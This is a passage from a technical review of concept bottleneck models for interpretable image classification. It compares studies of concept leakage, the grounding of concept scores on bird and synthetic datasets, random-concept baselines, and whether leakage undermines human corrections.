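Parisini and colleagues, who offer measures but no rival architecture, examined CEMs on their own datasets. They could not apply CTL and ICL to the vectors. The error in an information estimate depends on the quantity's number of dimensions, so subtracting an estimate for a single true value from one for a 16-number vector would be misleading. Instead, they compared the normalized information in the vectors across different CEMs, without subtracting the legitimate part.

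CEMs whose vectors carried more information about the label had higher task accuracy, while concept accuracy did not track task accuracy. In the original CEM paper, accuracy on CUB stayed essentially the same after the developers removed up to 90% of the concepts. Both findings suggest that much of the accuracy comes from information outside the named concepts.

Stronger training on the concepts lowered CTL and ICL for the probabilities that a CEM displays, as in an ordinary CBM, but it also made the vectors more informative about other concepts. A user who checked only the displayed probabilities would miss this increase, which matters because the label predictor uses the vectors. Where concepts are correlated, some of the increase is legitimate, and the simplified measure cannot separate that part from leakage.

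Training with random corrections can cause a further problem, which Parisini and colleagues call alignment leakage. Because a correction always supplies the vector that matches the concept's true value, the model can learn to put more information about the label into matching vectors than into mismatched ones. Corrections then help partly because they supply more informative vectors. The team found this on CUB and on a small artificial dataset, but not on three others. A CEM's good response to corrections is therefore weak evidence that it uses its concepts as a person would.

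Parisini and colleagues conclude that CEMs favor accuracy over interpretability. Almudévar and colleagues suggest that CEMs may be less interpretable than standard CBMs, but they cite that critique, so their remark is not separate evidence. Espinosa Zarlenga objects that nobody can test whether leakage makes a model uninterpretable until interpretability is defined. Parisini and colleagues do define it, as a person's ability to trace the output to the levels of meaningful concepts. CEMs don't meet this definition, because two birds with identical concept probabilities can get different predictions. If Espinosa Zarlenga rejects it, the original claim that CEMs overcome the accuracy trade-off needs a different definition of interpretability.

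He also argues that when concepts are incomplete, even a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions. This claim does not seem right for a hard CBM without a side channel. Its predictions may be worse, but they depend only on the concept values it displays.

### Information beyond the true concept

CTL subtracts one amount of information from another, so a loss of legitimate information can offset leaked information. Suppose four equally common species differ in whether they have a crest and a red belly, with one species for each combination, and the score labeled "crest" tracks the belly instead. The true crest value and the faulty score each carry 1 bit about the species, so CTL is 0, even though all the information in the score is about the belly. Concept accuracy would expose this extreme case, but a score could lose a little legitimate information and gain an equal amount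 of leaked information with little effect on accuracy.

Makonnen and colleagues, in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, use a quantity without this weakness, I(Y; Ĉ | C). It is the information that the predicted concepts add about the label once all the true concepts are known. In the example it is 1 bit. To estimate it, they train one classifier to predict the label from the true concepts and another to predict it from both the true and predicted concepts, then subtract the second classifier's average loss from the first's.

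The measure was tested on artificial data with 500 or 2,500 input features. Some features determined the true concepts, and others leaked into the predicted concepts and also influenced the label. Moving features from the second group to the first reduced the leak in 30 steps. The estimates fell as they should in nearly all settings, most reliably with XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. Random forests, another tree-based method, did worst and often gave negative estimates, which are impossible for a true amount of information. The negative estimates may occur because a classifier with extra inputs can overfit and end up with a higher loss.

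The main test checked that the estimates moved in the right direction, but not that they were the right size. It also used constructed concept scores instead of a trained concept bottleneck model. In a preliminary run with trained models on artificial data, leakage fell as λ rose, as expected. None of the tests used real data.

### Fictional robots and Sudoku boards

On real data, nobody knows exactly which concepts determine the label or which are missing. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (*Measuring What Matters*, 2026) therefore generate data from rules they set themselves. One program draws fictional robots that the model must classify as "Glorps" or "Drents". A round head, triangular ears and pointy feet, among other features, make a robot more likely to be a Glorp, while knees and elbows make it less likely. Feet come in ten shapes, five pointy and five flat. Another program draws Sudoku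 boards with handwritten digits. Each of the 27 concepts is whether one row, column or block is correct, and a board is valid only if all 27 are true.

The team compared an ordinary network with a standard CBM, a CEM and two other variants, ProbCBM and ECBM. ProbCBM represents each concept by a probability distribution over vectors, and ECBM is an energy-based model that learns how well concepts and labels fit together. The team trained the models on several lists of robot concepts. The "oracle" list included whether the feet were pointy. The "discovered" list named the six foot shapes in the training data, as an annotator who had seen only those robots might. In the test data, 40% of robots had one of four other shapes.

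With the oracle list, correcting concepts raised the CBM's accuracy from 84.5% to 92.0%, above the ordinary network's 88%. With the discovered list, it rose from 77.6% to only 85.7%, and none of the four architectures outperformed the ordinary network. The concept-based models did much better on Sudoku. The team required each model to be 99% accurate on the boards it labeled and let it leave the rest to a person. On clearly drawn boards, the four concept-based models labeled 53% to 80% without help, and the ordinary network labeled 2.6%.

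Skirzyński and colleagues also calculated CTL and ICL for the models trained on the discovered list. A separate test replaced some of each model's concept predictions with the same predictions rounded to "present" or "absent". Rounding didn't change whether a concept was predicted present or absent, so any loss of accuracy must come from discarding other information in the predictions. The last column of the table shows the change in accuracy on the robots selected for this test.

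| Architecture | CTL | ICL | Accuracy change with its own rounded predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 0.0523 | 0.0124 | 0.0 points |
| CEM | 0.0982 | 0.0240 | −18.0 points |
| ProbCBM | 0.1084 | 0.0414 | −17.7 points |
| ECBM | 0.0017 | 0.0000 | −6.0 points |

ECBM gets almost perfect leakage scores because, until someone intervenes, it predicts the label from its encoding of the image and not from its concept scores. Since the label does not depend on the concept scores, there is no reason for them to carry extra information about it. Supplying rounded concepts forced ECBM to predict from the concepts instead, and its accuracy fell. Espinosa Zarlenga's broader definition, which includes routes around the bottleneck, would count this as leakage.

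The CBM shows the opposite mismatch. Its CTL is about thirty times that of ECBM, yet rounding the scores did not change its accuracy. Its label predictor was trained on true concept values and apparently did not use the other information in the scores. CTL measures the information in a score, whether or not the model uses it.

The CEM results also show that the vectors contained the missing concept, but in a form that a label predictor trained on familiar feet could hardly use. A probe trained on the CEM's vectors for robots with unfamiliar feet predicted with 99% accuracy whether such feet were pointy. A probe trained on robots with familiar feet was only 30% to 90% accurate on the unfamiliar ones.

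The leakage scores come from a single training run, so the small difference between CEM and ProbCBM means little. The team also replaced ECBM's usual pretrained image network with a small one trained on images 32 pixels wide, which may have hurt its accuracy. They intend the benchmark to diagnose models, not to rank them.

The rounding test was most revealing when software supplied the concept labels. With labels from CLIP, a model that matches images to text, the CBM lost 14.7 points on the selected robots when it received the true concept values and 11.3 points when it received its own rounded predictions. Most of the loss therefore came from removing the extra information in the scores. Similarly, on photographs of 25 bird species, correcting every concept lowered the accuracy of a CBM with CLIP-based concepts from 84.8% to 44.5%, while a CBM trained on human labels improved from 39.6%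 to 70.6%. The bird figures also come from one run.

### What a low score establishes

If the label predictor receives only the concept scores, a low CTL is evidence that, on average, a concept's score carries little more information about the label than the concept's true value does. Because CTL is an average, it can be low even when one concept leaks a lot. The CBM in the table has twelve concepts, so its CTL of 0.0523 could come from one concept at 0.63 and eleven at zero. Parisini and colleagues also calculate leakage scores for each concept, which are more useful to someone deciding whether to trust a particular concept.

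Scores can also leak together even when none leaks alone. CTL uses one score at a time and ICL uses two, so both measures can be zero even when a pattern across three scores determines the label. The measure of Makonnen and colleagues uses all the scores at once and could detect such a pattern if its classifier can learn the pattern.

Developers have begun to use these measures as training objectives. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a version of CTL as a training loss. This version has a smoother estimator and squares the difference instead of cutting it off at zero, so training also penalizes scores that lose legitimate information. This is a reasonable way to reduce leakage, but a low CTL in a model trained this way is partly a result of the training and no longer an independent check.

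All of these measures also assume that the concept labels are correct. On CUB, Parisini and colleagues used the by-class labels, so a model could recognize a tanager by its overall shape and then predict the species' standard attributes. Such a model would have perfect concept accuracy and zero leakage on all of these measures.

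## Whether scores and accuracy rest on the named concepts

A concept score is grounded if it depends on the evidence a person would use to recognize that concept. For "red belly," that evidence is the color of the belly feathers. If a model predicts a tanager's attributes from the bird's overall shape, its score for "red belly" may be correct and free of leakage, but it is not grounded.

Leakage and poor grounding can occur separately. In the earlier crest example, the scores leak the species, but the encoder could still derive every score from the crest if the four species' crests differ in shape. The tanager model's fault is instead poor grounding. Rounding its scores, or fitting its label predictor to true concept values, would limit leakage but would not change which part of the photograph the encoder uses.

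Concept scores make poor explanations when they do not depend on the features they name. If a leaf hides a bird's belly, the score for "red belly" stays high, and a user may assume the model detected one. If the model mistakes the species, its scores for belly, wings and crest go wrong together, so users cannot treat them as separate checks on the answer.

### Saliency maps, masks and misleading prototypes

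Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, used saliency maps, which show how strongly each pixel affects a chosen output, to test whether concept predictions depend on the matching parts of the image. They trained joint and independent CBMs on CUB and made maps for photographs where both models predicted the concept correctly. For "wing pattern", both models' maps covered the whole bird. For "leg color", none of three saliency methods highlighted the leg. Joint training cannot be the only cause, because the independent model had the same problem.

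However, the paper shows saliency maps for only a few concepts, and its authors suspect that existing saliency methods may not suit CBMs. This is too little evidence for their conclusion that none of the concepts correspond to anything meaningful in the image.

They also measured leakage on the knee X-rays by training CBMs with a single concept. A predictor given one true concept value had an error between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. The joint CBM's error was between 0.44 and 0.50, almost as low as the 0.42 it reached with all ten concepts, so its one score must have carried much more information than the concept's value. The independent CBM's error was between 0.58 and 0.79, close to that of the predictor given true values. The independent CBM therefore showed little leakage on the knee X-rays, even though the independent model for birds appears to use the wrong part of the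 picture.

Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, measured how editing an image affects a model's concept scores. They define a concept's local region as the smallest set of pixels sufficient to determine it. A model respects locality if changes outside that region do not change the concept's score.

Their first test used simple pictures with a triangle or a square at each of up to eight positions. The shapes were independent of one another, so the models had no shortcut to learn, and every model predicted every concept perfectly. The team then searched for the changes outside a concept's region that would move its score most. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average shift was at least 0.4, and it exceeded 0.9 for networks with seven layers. This is a harsh test because the search can produce unrealistic images, so it shows that irrelevant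 pixels can move a score but not that they normally do.

The second test was closer to ordinary use. The team blacked out the part of the image showing either the concept or an unrelated one, and measured how much the score changed. They used CUB and COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes in which each concept is the presence of an object. The table includes the label-free CBM, whose concepts come from a language model.

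| Model | Birds: own part hidden | Birds: other part hidden | Scenes: own object hidden | Scenes: other object hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 0.113 | 0.107 | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.053 | 0.052 | not tested | not tested |
| CEM | 0.035 | 0.034 | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| ProbCBM | 0.008 | 0.007 | 0.024 | 0.008 |

A grounded score should move a lot in the first case and hardly at all in the second. On birds, the two figures are almost equal for every model. Covering a bird's tail, for instance, did not change the prediction of its tail color, which the model could apparently infer from the head and body. Raman and colleagues nonetheless call CEMs and ProbCBMs a "potential panacea", mainly because these designs resisted the adversarial changes better. The masking results don't support that. A score that barely moves whatever someone covers is stable, but it is not grounded. (Espinosa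 Zarlenga, the second author, is also the lead author of the CEM paper.)

The standard CBM did somewhat better on the everyday scenes, where objects occur in many combinations. Bird attributes occur in fixed combinations, and a theorem in the paper shows that if a concept is strongly correlated with enough others, a model can predict it with little error from the others alone. In such cases, high concept accuracy does not show that the model uses evidence of the concept itself.

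Prototype networks are also meant to be interpretable, but they use pictures instead of named concepts. The best-known one, ProtoPNet, compares patches of a new photograph with stored patches from its training images and shows the user the best matches. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested whether the patches it matches also look alike to people. They added noise that changed each pixel value by at most 8 steps out of 255, too little for a person to notice. In one example, the network matched a bird's head to a stored head before the noise was added. Afterwards, it matched the same stored head to the bird's stomach, with even higher similarity, and still identified the species correctly.

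In their other experiment, which involved no attack, they saved the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species as heavily compressed JPEG files and trained new networks. When they replaced a compressed test image with the original, the similarity scores dropped sharply, although the two images looked alike. The networks had partly matched compression artifacts, while the display pointed to a part of the bird. The same problem could easily arise with medical images from several hospitals. The paper illustrates both effects with examples from three networks but does not report how often the attack in the first experiment succeeds. Hoffmann and colleagues present the results as a call for caution. They also found that training on altered images made the networks more robust but somewhat less accurate.

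Even a sound match may not explain the network's answer. In *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) construct an example with two kinds of penguin. In one image, the strongest match is a royal penguin's beak, which has a similarity score of 8, and the network answers "royal penguin" by 115 points to 47. In another, the royal penguin's beak again scores 8, but an emperor penguin's beak and neck patch score 6 and 7, and the network answers "emperor penguin" by 137 to 115. A display that shows only the top match would give the same explanation for both answers.

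### How much the bird labels can support

*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, by Saralajew, Poeta and colleagues, is the most thorough test of grounding on CUB. The authors began with the labels and built models only to isolate causes, not to propose a competitor, so the study is close to neutral.

Saralajew and colleagues compared the by-class labels that most CBM research uses with the original by-instance labels, which record what one crowdworker saw in each photograph. The two agree on about 82% of image–concept pairs. Agreement rises to only 84% among the pairs for which the worker was most certain (about 55% of the total), so workers' uncertainty is not the main cause of the disagreement.

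The authors attribute the mismatch to hidden body parts, variation within a species that the majority vote erases, and workers' mistakes. Their appendix suggests that hidden parts matter less than the main text implies. A hidden part produces a by-class label of "present" and a by-instance label of "absent", but 64% to 65% of the disagreements are the reverse. Variation within a species can produce that pattern. For example, if most tanager photographs show red males, the by-class label for "yellow belly" is "absent", but the correct by-instance label for a yellowish female is "present".

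By-class labels also let a model score 100% on concept accuracy by identifying the species by any means and looking up its attributes. The CBM and CEM in the audit reached about 95% concept accuracy on these labels, although a model that reported exactly what the workers saw would reach only about 82%. Some of that difference may come from workers' mistakes, but two other results fit the lookup explanation. The same models scored 81% against the by-instance labels, almost exactly what the species lists themselves would score. The team also rounded the CEM's scores and compared them with all 200 species lists. On average, the closest list differed in only about 4 of 112 attributes, and it belonged to the right species 70.5% of the time.

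To test how well concepts that describe the individual photograph can identify a species, the team trained three kinds of classifier on the by-instance labels alone. The best, a small neural network, named the species correctly 37.5% of the time. Guessing would give 0.5%, so the concepts do help, but papers on CBMs and CEMs commonly report 70% or more.

A model could legitimately exceed 37.5% accuracy, because each label comes from one untrained worker and a yes-or-no answer omits useful detail, such as how curved a beak is. Cleaner labels for the same attributes would probably support higher accuracy. Saralajew and colleagues therefore treat 37.5% as the center of a reference band, and take accuracy far above it as a reason to find out where the extra accuracy comes from.

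### Where the extra accuracy comes from

The label predictor may use information outside the concept scores, or the scores may contain information about the species that does not come from the named attributes. To test for the first possibility, the team trained a probe to predict the species from a model's concept scores alone and compared the probe's accuracy with the model's. They call the difference the bypass gap.

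| Model | Labels | Model's own accuracy | Probe on scores | Bypass gap (points) | Probe on rounded scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEM | by-class | 76.91% | 69.68% | 7.23 | 69.54% |
| CEM | by-instance | 67.52% | 52.21% | 15.31 | 38.76% |
| CBM | by-class | 72.64% | 69.03% | 3.61 | 68.45% |
| CBM | by-instance | 58.20% | 57.16% | 1.04 | 52.06% |

Probes on the CEM's concept vectors reached 74.98% accuracy with by-class labels and 68.56% with by-instance labels, close to the CEM's own accuracy. The vectors therefore contained the information missing from the scores.

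Bypass cannot explain the gap for the standard CBM, because its label predictor receives only the scores. The authors suggest that the gap may partly reflect differences in training between the label predictor and the probe. If so, a gap of three or four points can arise without any bypass, and the CEM's gap of 7.23 points is weaker evidence of bypass than it looks. A safer comparison is between the two probes on the CEM, which differ only in their input. The probe on the vectors beats the probe on the scores by 5.30 points with by-class labels and by 16.34 with by-instance labels. So the CEM does bypass its scores, and much more so when the labels describe individual photographs.

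Rounding the concept scores, the usual remedy for leakage, made almost no difference with labels assigned by class. The lists of attributes identify the species, so even a rounded score can help indicate which species the model has recognized.

The probes also show that the bypass accounts for only part of the extra accuracy. With by-class labels, probes using the scores alone reached 69% to 70% accuracy, nearly twice the reference figure. To find out how species information gets into the scores, the team varied the design of one model. Each concept had its own part of the network, which searched the picture for the best match to that concept. The network learned only from concept labels, and a linear probe then predicted the species from the scores.

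The main change was to the receptive field, the area of the image that can affect a single internal value. In ResNet50, a standard image network, the receptive field covers most or all of the 224-pixel-wide image. BagNet, a similar network, restricts it to a small square patch.

| Receptive field | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from scores |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image (ResNet50) | 95.8% | 72% |
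| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 43% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 16% |

Much of the information about the species is thus lost when each score has to come from one small patch. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that most of this information had come from outside the local evidence. This is plausible, but small patches also remove evidence that a person would use. A wing pattern may not fit into a patch 33 pixels wide. Concept accuracy also fell along with species accuracy. Replacing ResNet50 with BagNet may also change more than the receptive field. Saralajew and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

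They also say that the 33-pixel model carries roughly as much information about the species as the true concepts do. It reached 43% with by-class labels and 25% with by-instance labels, and they place both within the band around 37.5%. But they never state the band's width, and the first figure is about 5 points above 37.5% while the second is about 12 points below.

Joint training gave a cleaner comparison because the network stayed the same. When the 33-pixel model also learned to predict the species, the accuracy of a probe that identified species from the model's concept scores rose from 43% to 55%, while concept accuracy fell from 90.4% to 70.6%.

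The evidence on the other two suspected causes is weaker. The team expected sharing one representation across all concepts to bring in information about the species, but it lowered the probe's accuracy from 72% to 65% with ResNet50 and from 43% to 21% with 33-pixel patches. Concept accuracy fell too. They attribute this to their scoring method, which works badly with a shared representation. All versions in the sweep used this method, which compares the directions of vectors and ignores their lengths.

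In a separate study of a standard CBM, removing the lengths cut species accuracy from 39.8% to 3.4% but barely affected concept accuracy, which went from 82.8% to 81.6%. The lengths apparently helped to identify the species, though a CBM that starts at 39.8% is far weaker than usual. The authors say that their grid does not cover every combination of settings. The sweep therefore identifies likely routes but cannot show how much of a published model's accuracy comes from each.

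### The head as a stand-in for the rest of the bird

Small patches let the team trace each score to the exact place it came from. CUB marks the position of 15 body parts in each photograph, so they could check whether the strongest response to "red belly" was near the belly. They counted a hit if the center of the patch was within about 34 pixels of the marked part. The table gives the share of hits for the 33-pixel model under each kind of label.

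| Part named in the concept | By-class labels | By-instance labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Body | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Wing | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Tail | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Leg | 0.03 | 0.04 |

With by-class labels, the model mostly used the head, even for concepts about the body, wings and tail. The head is distinctive, and every photograph of a species is labeled with the same attributes, so a patch that identifies the species predicts all of them. By-instance labels weakened this shortcut but did not make the model well grounded. In a stricter test, the team took pairs of concepts that name the same feature on different parts and asked whether the response was closer to the right part. The model succeeded 56.9% of the time with by-instance labels and 51.9% with by-class labels, compared with 50% by chance.

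The test included only concepts that were present, visible and correctly predicted, so it did not cover false alarms. Standard CBMs cannot be traced as exactly, but they seem to have the same problem. According to Saralajew and colleagues, Huang and colleagues reported in 2024 that most concepts in standard CBMs failed a similar test with eight different image networks.

The occlusion test works on any model. The team blurred the part that a concept refers to and measured how far the concept's score fell, then blurred random areas and unrelated parts for comparison. Both models learned from by-class labels. For the CEM, whose scores run from 0 to 1, blurring the right part lowered the score by only 0.034 on average, which was 0.017 more than for a random area and 0.003 more than for an unrelated part. Yet the same blurring changed the CEM's species prediction in 19.4% of cases, so a user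 who inspected the scores would see almost no sign of what had changed the prediction.

The 33-pixel model responded much more strongly than the CEM, though their raw numbers are not comparable because the 33-pixel model's scores run from −1 to 1. Blurring the part a concept describes lowered its score by 0.437, compared with roughly 0.08 for blurring a random area. Most of this drop came from concepts about the head. Blurring the head lowered their scores by 0.755, while blurring other parts lowered the scores for concepts about those parts by only 0.135.

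By-class labels mark "red belly" as present even when the belly is out of sight, so a CEM that still predicts "red belly" when the belly is blurred is doing what its training rewarded. The team did not repeat the occlusion test on models trained with by-instance labels, so it is unclear how much of this insensitivity comes from the architecture and how much from the labels. They also argue that correcting an ungrounded score can cause a wrong species prediction, because the label predictor has learned to treat the score as evidence about the species, but they ran no interventions to test this. The results come from one dataset with unusually noisy labels.

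### Random concepts as a baseline

Most datasets have no marked body parts, but a cruder check is possible on any dataset. If a model's accuracy depends on its concepts, replacing them with meaningless ones should lower it. This check matters most for the many recent CBMs whose concepts come from a language model and whose concept labels come from other software, because the concepts and labels may not have been checked by anyone.

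The 2024 paper *VLG-CBM* included such a baseline. Because enough random concepts can reproduce any linear classifier, it limited the number of effective concepts, which is the average number of concepts with a non-zero weight for each class. The table gives accuracy with five effective concepts per class. "Random" is a model whose concept layer had untrained random weights, and "VLG-CBM" is the paper's own model, which uses an object detector to check whether each concept is visible. ImageNet and CIFAR-100 are general collections of labeled pictures.

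| Dataset and image network | Random | Label-free CBM | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, ResNet-18 | 68.91% | 53.51% | 75.79% |
| CUB, CLIP | 25.37% | 31.35% | 60.38% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 41.49% | 60.30% | 73.15% |
| ImageNet, CLIP | 18.04% | 52.88% | 59.74% |
| CIFAR-100, CLIP | 29.52% | 56.52% | 65.73% |

In the first row, random concepts beat the concepts from a language model by 15 points. One likely reason is that Tapli and colleagues, as researchers often do, used a ResNet-18 already trained to classify the birds in CUB. Its outputs separate the species so well that a few random combinations of those outputs are enough to tell the species apart. The VLG-CBM paper reports that random concepts do much worse under the five-concept limit and concludes that the limit controls leakage. Random concepts do much worse in the other four rows, but they came within 7 points of VLG-CBM on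 the standard benchmark for CBMs with the standard image network.

They made a better case against explanations that list only a model's top concepts. On CUB, they removed all but the five largest weights for each species and counted how many predictions changed. The share was 49% for the label-free CBM, 81% for LaBo and 98% for LM4CV, the last two being other designs with concepts from language models. In all three, the top five concepts were often not enough to account for the answer, as in the penguin example. The share was 0.12% for VLG-CBM, which its developers had already limited to five concepts per class.

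Without such a limit, random concepts do well against newer methods. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) studied CBMs that add a concept layer to an already trained image network. On CUB and CIFAR-100, layers trained on meaningful concepts were only marginally more accurate than layers trained on the same number of random concepts.

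Their mathematics helps explain why fairly few random concepts can be enough. Suppose a network has 512 outputs, but they vary in only 50 independent ways across real photographs. Each random concept is a weighted sum of the outputs, so 50 of them give 50 equations in 50 unknowns. A label predictor can then recover all 512 outputs and classify the image as the original network would. The exact result assumes the variation is linear, which is only approximately true of real networks.

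The team used artificial pictures of objects with a known shape, color and texture to test whether accurate models had learned their concepts. Each of the 36 classes was a combination of these attributes. The team tested each concept layer first with a label predictor trained on its scores and then with a fixed rule that gives the right class whenever the concepts are right.

| Source of the concept labels | Concept accuracy | Class accuracy, trained predictor | Class accuracy, fixed rule |
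|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, same kind of picture | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, very different pictures | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3, another image model | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO, the detector in VLG-CBM | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The trained predictor was almost perfect every time, so its accuracy did not show which concept layers had failed. With the fixed rule, the layer trained on Grounding DINO's labels scored 4%, barely better than the roughly 3% expected from guessing. That layer's concept accuracy was 85%, so concept accuracy did not reveal the failure either. Grounding DINO learned from natural photographs and often missed shapes on a white background, so the 4% is not an estimate of how it performs on photographs of birds.

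The third row shows that a layer can still learn a concept when some of its labels are wrong. For a linear concept layer, Schmalwasser and colleagues show that errors are harmless if E[δ(x) · fⱼ(x)] = 0 for every output fⱼ of the image network, where δ(x) is the error in the label for image x and E is the average over images. Random errors satisfy this on average and cancel out. But if a labeling model reports a boat whenever it detects water, its errors correlate with the outputs that respond to water, and the layer learns to detect water instead of boats. All three labeling models made systematic errors of this kind, both on CUB and on the artificial pictures.

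Schmalwasser and colleagues distinguish this fault from leakage and call a concept layer faithful if it predicts the true concept labels as well as possible on the images where people will use it. Faithfulness in this sense is weaker than grounding, because with by-class labels on CUB, a model that recognized the species and looked up its attributes would count as faithful. Beating the random baseline does not establish grounding either, since a layer that encodes the species would also beat it.

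On current evidence, whether accuracy rests on concepts written by language models depends on the architecture. Tapli and colleagues found that nonsense could replace such concepts with almost no loss of accuracy in a linear CBM, but not in one with a non-linear encoder. Even in the non-linear model, accuracy can change while the concept scores stay the same. When they retrained only its label predictor to imitate an ordinary classifier, accuracy rose from 82.27% to 85.47%.

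They also propose a check that developers can run before training. A vision-language model rates how well each concept fits an image, and the check measures how evenly the ratings are spread over the 100 best-fitting concepts. On ImageNet100, the spread was equivalent to about 39 equally strong concepts when a language model wrote the concepts, and about 90 when the concepts came from an article on Roman law. The difference was much smaller on CUB, with about 74 for the human-annotated bird attributes and about 89 for the Roman law terms, so the attributes were only slightly more selective than words unrelated to birds.

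## Whether leakage spoils human correction

The main practical promise of a CBM is that a person can correct it. But if a concept score also carries leaked information, entering the true value erases that information. In the earlier crest example, the four species' scores run from 0.6 for the cardinal to 0.9 for the waxwing. Suppose a birder confirms that a titmouse has a crest by setting its score to 1. The label predictor matches this to the closest species score, the waxwing's 0.9, so its answer changes from "titmouse" to "waxwing". If the birder does the same for all four species, accuracy falls from 100% to 25%, even though every value entered is true.

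Havasi and colleagues argued in 2022 that leakage spoils human correction. They tested this on hospital records and on CUB, using an oracle to supply the true concept values. Soft models trained sequentially or jointly quickly got worse as the oracle corrected more concepts, and they still made mistakes after receiving every true value. Hard models and independently trained soft models improved. In both datasets the concepts completely determine the label, so missing concepts cannot explain the difference.

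Interventions are therefore a useful test of whether a model uses its concepts properly, but a poor result can have more than one cause. On the knee X-rays, Koh and colleagues found that the independent model did slightly worse than the others before any correction, but best once the oracle had corrected all ten concepts. Only its label predictor was trained on true concept values, so the corrected values differed from the predicted scores the others were trained on. Leakage is one reason for that difference, but ordinary errors and uncertainty also contribute.

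Later papers make the same criticism. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) blames leakage for "erratic behavior under interventions" and measures it as any accuracy above the best that the true concepts allow. It exempts models with side channels, which can legitimately exceed that limit. The paper therefore treats extra information as a fault when a concept score carries it, but accepts the same information when it passes through a side channel.

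### The case for allowing some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues in an ICML 2026 position paper that leakage can spoil corrections but does not have to, and that useful models often need some leakage.

He starts from the premise that concept lists are usually incomplete. Labeling every training example is expensive, and developers cannot easily foresee which concepts a task will need. Reptiles, for example, are hard to recognize from a list without "scales". Language models can write longer lists, but he notes that CBMs built on them still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks, and infers that the lists lack relevant information. That inference is a little quick, since poor concept detection would also lower accuracy. CUB may make the problem look less common than it is, because its 112 concepts count as complete only under the by-class labels.

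His next premise is that a strict bottleneck loses accuracy when concepts are missing. He kept a random 7 of CUB's 28 groups of related attributes, which left 22 concepts. An independently trained CBM then identified 47.61% of the birds. He considers such a loss unacceptable in practice and cites user studies in which people valued accuracy above interpretability. That judgment will not suit every use. A hospital that has to justify each decision might prefer a less accurate model whose reasons it can state in full.

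If the concepts leave out information needed to predict the label, the label predictor has to get it from the image through leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign when it supplies this information without interfering with human corrections.

### Sufficiency, localization and the intervention loss

His definition splits the representation of each concept i into a part C̄ᵢ that an intervention replaces and a residual part Rᵢ that it leaves unchanged. In a hybrid CBM, for example, which adds free units to the bottleneck, the concept scores are the replaceable parts and the free units are a residual that all the concepts share.

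Benign leakage requires two conditions. Sufficiency means that the residual parts together, R, contain everything the image reveals about the label beyond the true concepts:

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

Suppose a model has to distinguish tanagers, cardinals and crows with "red belly" as its only concept. The concept's true value separates crows from the other two, so the free units must carry whatever separates tanagers from cardinals.

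Localization means that the replaceable part of a concept adds as much information about the label as the concept's true value would:

I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ)

The subscript −i stands for all the other concepts. If the free units also stored the belly color, the score for "red belly" would add no information to them, and the left side would fall to zero. The label predictor could then predict the label without using the score, and correcting the score would have no effect on the prediction.

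To encourage sufficiency, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training objective, the intervention loss L_int. It is the average task loss after every predicted concept has received its true value. For given free units, the lowest value this loss can reach is

H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C)

Training cannot change H(Y | C), the uncertainty about the label that remains once the true concepts are known. It can lower the minimum only by putting more of the missing information into R, as sufficiency requires. The proof assumes that corrections leave R unchanged and that the label predictor can represent the best rule. Computing the loss takes one more pass through the label predictor, and adding it to a CEM lengthened training by about 10%.

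The loss does not enforce localization directly, but Espinosa Zarlenga expects localization to follow because networks tend to learn the simplest solution available. During training, the network repeatedly receives the true value of "red belly" in the same place, and using it there is simpler than storing a second copy elsewhere. He calls this a hypothesis and offers some evidence for it. He trained a network without a concept loss, but replaced 22 of its neurons with the true concept values whenever he computed L_int. Those neurons came to predict their concepts with an average ROC-AUC of 80.79%, where 50% is chance.

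### A hybrid model with 500 free units

On the 22-concept version of CUB, some leaky models responded to corrections about as well as the independent CBM, or better. They included CEMs, ProbCBMs and hybrid CBMs with few free units. Others barely improved or got worse, among them joint CBMs that pass on unbounded scores, hybrid CBMs with many free units, and CEMs trained without random corrections. With all 112 concepts, every leaky model he tested improved at least a little. This fits poorly with the result of Havasi and colleagues, who also used all 112. The two teams' joint models may differ in the weight on the concept loss or in how corrected values enter the model.

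Havasi and colleagues also provide some support for the defense. Koh and colleagues had warned that a side channel could make it impossible to intervene cleanly on one concept. Havasi and colleagues tested this with side-channel models that had partial lists of concepts. On the hospital records, corrections worked as well in these models as in one trained on the full list. On the birds, corrections were less effective for the first one or two groups and then caught up.

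Espinosa Zarlenga's main example is a hybrid CBM with 22 concept scores and 500 free units, trained with L_int. It identified 73.31% of the birds, compared with 47.61% for the independent CBM, and its accuracy rose when an oracle corrected its concepts. Its concept scores were almost as good as the independent CBM's, with a mean ROC-AUC of 93.65% against 93.90%.

He also compared how the two models weighted their concepts. Both label predictors are linear, so each species has one weight per input. On average, 4.31 of the five inputs with the largest weights for a species were the same in the hybrid model and the independent CBM. The average was 4.45 for two independent CBMs trained from different random starts, but only 2.01 for the independent CBM and a hybrid CBM trained without L_int. The pattern held for longer and shorter lists of top weights.

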